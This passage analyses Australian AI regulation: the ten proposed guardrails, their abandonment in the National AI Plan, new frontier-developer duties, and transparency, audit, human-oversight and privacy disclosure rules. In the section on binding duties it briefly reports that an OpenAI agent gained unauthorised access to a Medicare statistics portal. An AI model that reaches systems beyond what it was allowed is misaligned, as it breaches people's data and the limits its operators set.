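The department replaced the three levels with a single high-risk category. A firm would consider whether foreseeable uses could harm human rights, health and safety, a person's legal position or similarly important interests, groups of people, society, the economy or the environment. It would also consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. This test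 would capture the loss of the home much more easily, because the assessor would have to consider effects on the person and access to essential services.

The department treated general-purpose models, including foundation models, separately because nobody could foresee all their uses. It proposed applying the ten guardrails to all of these models, but asked whether it should use a narrower test, such as one based on the amount of computation used in training.

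| Guardrail | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish a process that sets out responsibilities and how the organisation will comply |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks, then remove or reduce them |
| 3. Data and security | Protect the system and check the quality and origin of its data |
| 4. Testing | Test before release and monitor afterwards |
| 5. Human oversight | Enable people to intervene |
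| 6. Notice | Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content |
| 7. Challenge | Give affected people a way to contest outcomes |
| 8. Supply chain | Share information with other organisations involved |
| 9. Records | Keep documents that let outsiders check compliance |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before release and repeat the check periodically |

Several of these guardrails addressed criticisms in the submission. Weatherall and colleagues had criticised the discussion paper for omitting data quality from its list of duties. The eighth guardrail would require a deployer to report serious failures to the developer, so the health app's provider could no longer withhold complaints about them.

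The records and conformity checks would apply to high-risk systems, but firms would still decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. A firm that wrongly decided its system was not high-risk could avoid the duties that might expose the mistake. The submission's requirement to keep a written justification for a lower rating would have helped to address this problem. The department asked whether it should use a list of high-risk uses instead, and noted that the final EU Act has exceptions for minor tasks within listed uses.

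The conformity assessment guardrail had a similar weakness. Developers, outside bodies or government agencies could carry out the checks, and the department acknowledged that the choice depended on who had the expertise. Letting developers do the checks themselves would avoid the problem of Australia's shortage of certifiers, but it would make the checks somewhat less independent.

The government offered three ways to make the guardrails law:

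- **Sector by sector:** Parliament would add them to existing laws as needed.
- **Framework law:** One statute would set common definitions and duties, and existing regulators would enforce them through amended versions of their own laws.
- **AI Act:** One statute would contain the definitions and duties along with its own arrangements for enforcement and monitoring.

The framework law was arguably closest to the submission's preference for existing regulators and consistent rules. But any of the three options could have repeated the problem of targeting AI, since the guardrails were for AI systems and the government was handling automated decisions by its own agencies in a separate reform. The department acknowledged gaps in remedies and difficulties of proof, but enforcement and liability would depend on which option the government chose.

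Weatherall welcomed the paper, and was "really pleased", according to the ADM+S announcement, that the government recognised the link between responsible use and the benefits of AI. Weatherall had advised on the proposals, so this reaction is weak evidence of how outsiders received them. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, favoured relying on existing rules, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who thought that view poorly supported. The department itself raised concerns about cost, warning that record-keeping could be a major burden for small and medium-sized businesses, and asked how to reduce it.

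### The National AI Plan drops the guardrails

On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan and abandoned the proposal. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, reports that there would be no standalone AI Act and the ten guardrails would not become mandatory. *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the Plan, which keeps established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks".

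The government argued that Australia already had strong laws that applied whatever technology a firm used. It would clarify those laws where necessary and give businesses more guidance, according to *Australia now has a national AI plan*, by the law firm Piper Alderman. The new AI Safety Institute would watch for emerging risks. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, also stressed the value of regulatory certainty.

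The government's decision to keep relying on general laws resembles the ADM+S argument against regulating "AI". But ADM+S had also asked for reforms to those laws and for new preventive duties, and the government postponed many of those reforms.

Weatherall and two other contributors to the submission made this criticism on the day of the release. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal". They wrote that the government's claim to have an adequate legal framework would be more credible if the Plan had dealt with the backlog of reforms on privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated government decisions. They linked the light-touch approach to the government's wish to attract data centres, and noted that more than 75% of Australians wanted AI regulation. That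 figure does not show support for these ten guardrails in particular.

"Reversal" is a fair word for the change since September 2024, when the department called for coordinated action and warned that existing laws mostly covered deployers rather than developers. Piper Alderman goes further and says the government had promised mandatory guardrails, but in its interim response the government had promised only to consider them.

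IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that supporters praised the national plan's focus on innovation, while legal and academic critics thought existing laws left organisations exposed. In Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*, the Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the government's position as "glib assurances".

Rules written too early may target the wrong risks, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. Bello y Villarino and Fraser cite the technology scholar David Collingridge on the opposite danger, that by the time the need for change is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. They also found almost no Australian test cases on AI in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law. A firm that asks its lawyers how those laws apply to its model may therefore get an uncertain answer, which weakens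 the claim that relying on existing law provides certainty.

### Binding duties return for frontier developers

The government changed course again within a year, at least for the most advanced models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After OpenAI reported the breach, the government commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced the planned AI safety regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

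Developers would have to report incidents, allow independent evaluations, and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. According to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, they would also have to assess risks and make continuing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties, and the review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

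These plans include consequences for non-compliance that the 2024 proposals lacked, and the duty to allow outside evaluation makes it harder for a developer to understate its own risks. They would also test whether penalties for breaching a safety duty can change behaviour without new rights to sue. But the duties depend on how advanced a developer's models are, whereas most of the 2024 proposals depended on how an organisation used AI. The November plan would impose no new duties on an employer using an ordinary CV scanner or an agency whose simple software wrongly stops a benefit. Protection for a person who loses their home as a result still depends on the separate reforms to government decision-making.

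## Transparency and human oversight

A person who wrongly loses a benefit can challenge the software behind the decision only if they know it was used. Weatherall and colleagues wanted the law to require transparency about AI and automated decisions in the public and private sectors, but they thought a duty simply to be "transparent" would fail. Australian guidance did not define the word consistently. The national AI ethics framework paired it with "explainability", New South Wales tied it to people's ability to contest a decision, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman required AI to be "understandable".

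A firm with a vague duty to be transparent can choose the interpretation that suits it. A lender might publish one line saying that it uses AI, or a 90-page technical manual that no borrower could follow, and call either one transparent. Disclosure is also of little use to people who cannot act on it, such as a loan applicant who learns that a model scored them 31 out of 100 but cannot correct the data or appeal. Weatherall and colleagues also cited research suggesting that tools for explaining AI systems can make people trust those systems too much.

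### Four questions about a refused benefit

Weatherall and colleagues broke transparency down into four questions: for what purpose, for whom, of what, and how. The table applies these questions to a hypothetical case in which a federal agency refuses someone rent assistance because its software counted a one-off redundancy payment as regular income. It covers the applicant, the court that hears the dispute and an outside auditor.

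| For whom | For what purpose | Of what | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | To correct the error or appeal | The income figure, the rule applied and the way to seek review | A plain letter with the decision |
| Court | To decide whether the refusal was lawful | The version of the software in use that day, the applicant's data and the part any official played | Documents and expert evidence |
| Auditor | To find out whether the error affects other people | Results for many different kinds of applicant | Permission to run test cases |

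The auditor needs to know about other applicants, so the letter would not help, and the applicant could not use the auditor's results to find out which figure to correct.

Weatherall and colleagues used three levels of technical access from a 2022 paper on AI in tort litigation by Henry Fraser, Aaron Snoswell and Rhyle Simcock. Descriptive access means seeing documentation and data logs. In the rent case, a log might show the redundancy payment entered as fortnightly income. Query access means choosing any input and seeing the output, so an auditor could submit the same application with and without the payment. Debugging access is what a developer has while building a system or looking for bugs. It could let an expert trace the refusal to the step that misclassified the payment. Even debugging access to a machine-learning model may not produce a reason that a court can use, because the model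 may contain no single step that corresponds to such a reason.

Giving everyone this much information about every system would be expensive and wasteful. Weatherall and colleagues therefore proposed that disclosure should increase with risk. Investigators of a serious crash involving a self-driving car need far more information than someone buying a robotic vacuum cleaner. Governments should usually disclose more than companies because they can impose decisions on people who have no other provider. Private firms that deliver essential services or act for the government fall in between.

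The rule is sensible, but it works only if firms rate their own risks honestly.

### Trade secrets and the O'Brien case

*O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), a New South Wales tribunal case, shows how an agency's use of a contractor can block access to information. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the case concerned a request for information about an algorithm that had denied the requester social housing benefits. The agency initially refused because its contractor held the information. Trade secrets were also a key reason for denying access. The state's Information and Privacy Commission said the case raised "urgent questions" about access to information held by contractors and agencies.

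The two obstacles need different remedies. Narrowing trade secret protection does not help if the agency never receives the documents, and an agency that receives them may still withhold them as confidential. Weatherall and colleagues proposed that legislation or procurement contracts should require suppliers to disclose essential information about an algorithm to regulators, independent experts or the public. They also proposed that freedom of information law should ensure access to information held by private contractors. They wanted to keep trade secret protection but balance it against other public interests.

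The software industry group BSA argued in June 2026 that transparency should be meaningful to individuals while preserving innovation, security and intellectual property. A contract could meet many of these aims by letting the auditor in the rent case examine the code in confidence. But a supplier has a weak case for keeping secret the rule that counts a redundancy payment as income, since that rule decides who receives public money. Agencies need to settle these terms before signing, because a supplier has little reason to accept them afterwards.

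### Registers and audits

Weatherall and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, senior officials might have only a limited idea of how much automation their own government used. They suggested a public register of high-risk automated systems, at least for government agencies, and pointed to Amsterdam's algorithm register and a British standard for recording such systems. A register could also cover software that makes no decision itself, such as a program that selects people for welfare fraud checks. Courts and tribunals may never examine such a program for bias because they review individual decisions.

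A register entry only describes what an agency believes its system does. An audit can test that description by querying the system repeatedly and comparing the outputs. If a fault appears at random in one of every thousand attempts, an auditor who runs 3,000 automated tests has about a 95% chance of seeing it. The EU already required audits under its Digital Services Act, although many of the methods and tools were still new.

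Auditors cannot easily query a system that shows every user something different. To study these systems, ADM+S researchers used "data donation", in which volunteers install software that records what a platform shows them, in projects including an observatory of Facebook advertisements. With enough volunteers, this method could reveal that a platform was showing a job advertisement mostly to men. Weatherall and colleagues wanted investment in these tools as national research infrastructure.

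### Notices and explanations

The discussion paper proposed notices that only had to say AI was involved, which Weatherall and colleagues called "much too narrow". A rental applicant, for example, would learn that the agency had used AI but not which income figure to dispute. They also asked why low-risk systems needed no notice, when emerging rules elsewhere generally treated notice as a baseline.

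This last objection does not fit well with their own view that people do not need information about every low-risk system. A brief notice is easy to provide, but people who see one on every spam filter may stop reading them. Notices make more sense when people are talking to a system or when it affects a decision about them.

Weatherall and colleagues also found the paper's terms for explanations unclear, including "general explainability" and "system explainability". They acknowledged that researchers did not yet know which explanations suited which decisions, or whether current methods offered people anything meaningful. An explanation might distract from a closer inquiry into why the agency made the decision.

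### The human in the loop

The discussion paper relied on a "human in the loop" for medium- and high-risk systems, meaning a person who oversees an automated process or makes the final decision. Weatherall and colleagues said this was often "more a symbol of good governance" than a proven safeguard. They cited Ben Green's 2022 article on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. They also cited Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) for the finding that automated tasks become harder for people to monitor as they grow more complex.

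Workload makes the problem worse. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so they will probably accept most of them. Sometimes a person cannot act in time. If a satellite has to avoid space debris, waiting for instructions from the ground may increase the danger, and thorough testing beforehand is more useful.

Having a human decision-maker can also distract from faults in the software. If the rent applicant can challenge only the official's final approval, nobody may examine how the program calculates income. Weatherall and colleagues added that blaming Robodebt on the lack of a human decision-maker let politicians present a policy failure as a technical mistake.

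Their legal example was *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a computer-generated letter about a taxpayer's debt. By their account, the majority of the court held that there was no reviewable "decision" without a human thought process. This let authorities go back on what their systems had told people. Suppose an agency's software writes to someone that they no longer owe $5,000, and the agency later demands the money. If no official had considered the matter, the agency could say that it had never made a decision.

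The case is a good argument for treating automated outcomes as legally binding decisions. It is weaker evidence against human oversight, because the court was defining what counts as a decision, not ordering an agency to have a person oversee its software. A statute could recognise automated decisions and still give people the right to have an official reconsider them.

Such a right would be worth keeping because a reviewer can hear facts that the software never received, such as the reason for the redundancy payment, and can spend an hour on a disputed case instead of two minutes on every case. Review only works if the reviewer can see how the system reached its result and has the authority to overturn it. Weatherall and colleagues accepted that oversight could help if designers understood which tasks people do well and made clear who was responsible for what.

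### Labels and watermarks in the interim response

In January 2024 the Australian Government listed transparency duties it might consult on. Developers or deployers might have to tell users when they were dealing with AI or AI-generated content. They might also have to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses, report on the data used to train a model, and share information about testing.

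The government's transparency options went well beyond a notice that AI was in use, and they matched several items on the ADM+S list of information that people might need. They did not include an explanation of the outcome for a particular person or details of who was buying and using AI systems, which were also on the list. The government mentioned a human in the loop only as a proposal from submissions, though it included human oversight in the September 2024 guardrails.

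The immediate step was to discuss voluntary labelling and watermarking with industry for high-risk settings. A watermark is a signal added to AI-generated material so that people or software can recognise it later. Weatherall and colleagues had included labelling among the possible forms of disclosure, but they had several doubts about making watermarks compulsory:

- It was hard to say when the duty should apply. A two-word email reply suggested by software hardly needs a label.
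- Signed content could contain identifiers for a person's device, which might help others track them.
- Large companies could add watermarks, but it was less clear how a rule could reach open-source models and modified versions of them.
- Labels could disadvantage people with disabilities, or from different language backgrounds, who use AI to communicate on equal terms.

Open-source models pose the most serious problem for using watermarks to prevent deception. Someone making a fake video can choose a model that adds no watermark, and viewers may then trust the video because it has no label. A voluntary scheme has the same weakness, although limiting it to high-risk settings would avoid labelling trivial emails.

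Weatherall and colleagues also wrote that universal approximation theorems ruled out any generally reliable technical way to tell AI material from human material. This overstates the theorems, which show that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. They do not show that any actual model writes exactly as people do, and they do not rule out watermarks, which developers add deliberately.

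### Disclosure duties in late 2026

Australia now has several disclosure rules, but the main one for companies does not start until 10 December 2026. The table draws on the *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, and on material from the law firm Holding Redlich.

| Source of the duty | Who must comply | What they must provide | Position in early December 2026 |
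|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | Federal agencies under the Act | Published information that they use in making decisions | In force |
| Federal policy on AI in government | Federal agencies | A public statement on their use of AI | In force as policy, not statute |
| Western Australian privacy law | Bodies regulated by the state Act | Notice of significant automated decisions, information on request and a way to ask for human intervention | Start date of 1 July 2026 |
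| Privacy Act | Federal agencies, organisations with turnover above $3 million and some others | A description of automated decisions in their privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

Compliance with the first of these duties has been poor. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed in their published information that they did so. Another two probably used automation without disclosing it there. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 agencies used it.

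The required AI statements do not fill this gap, because an agency can publish one without mentioning simpler software of the kind used in Robodebt. In its statement, reproduced in AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, the industry department promises no AI decisions affecting people "without human oversight". How much this protects people depends on the overseers' time and authority. The privacy regulator went a little further in October 2026, when it added to its own statement a register of its AI uses and a commitment to report high-risk ones to the Digital Transformation Agency, according to AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. Victoria's information commissioner also expects public bodies to tell people when an AI system deals with them directly and to explain what it is for and how it works, according to OVIC's *Public transparency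 when using AI and automated systems* (2025).

The new Privacy Act duty covers more than AI. It applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or plays a substantial and direct part in one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. In the OAIC's example, the duty applies to a spreadsheet that ranks callers to a domestic violence hotline if staff rely heavily on the ranking to decide whom to call first. A spreadsheet that only works out callers' ages would probably not be covered. The duty covers decisions made from 10 December even if the system is older, according to the OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025).

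The OAIC published guidance on 30 September, announced in its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that an organisation cannot avoid the duty to disclose the software's role simply by having a person approve the result. This deals with one of the submission's concerns about human oversight.

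The required disclosure is limited, however. An organisation must list the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or substantially assist. It does not have to notify the person affected, answer their questions or let them contest the outcome, and it can withhold commercially confidential information. The OAIC calls the duty "less onerous" than Western Australia's. The Privacy Act generally does not cover state agencies, so the duty would not have helped the requester in *O'Brien*.

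Its reach was also uncertain for people who never learn that software has excluded them. In May the regulator asked the public whether it counts as a "decision" when a job site's algorithm does not show a female graduate an engineering vacancy. Even if it does, a general description in the site's privacy policy would not identify the vacancies she had missed.

The regulator is checking privacy policies more actively. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* describes a review of about 60 businesses' policies, and on 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers. Those notices came a week before the duty on automated decisions begins, so they did not enforce it. The agency in the rent case could comply with that duty by stating in its privacy policy that a program uses income data to assess applications, even if the program still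 counted redundancy payments as regular income.
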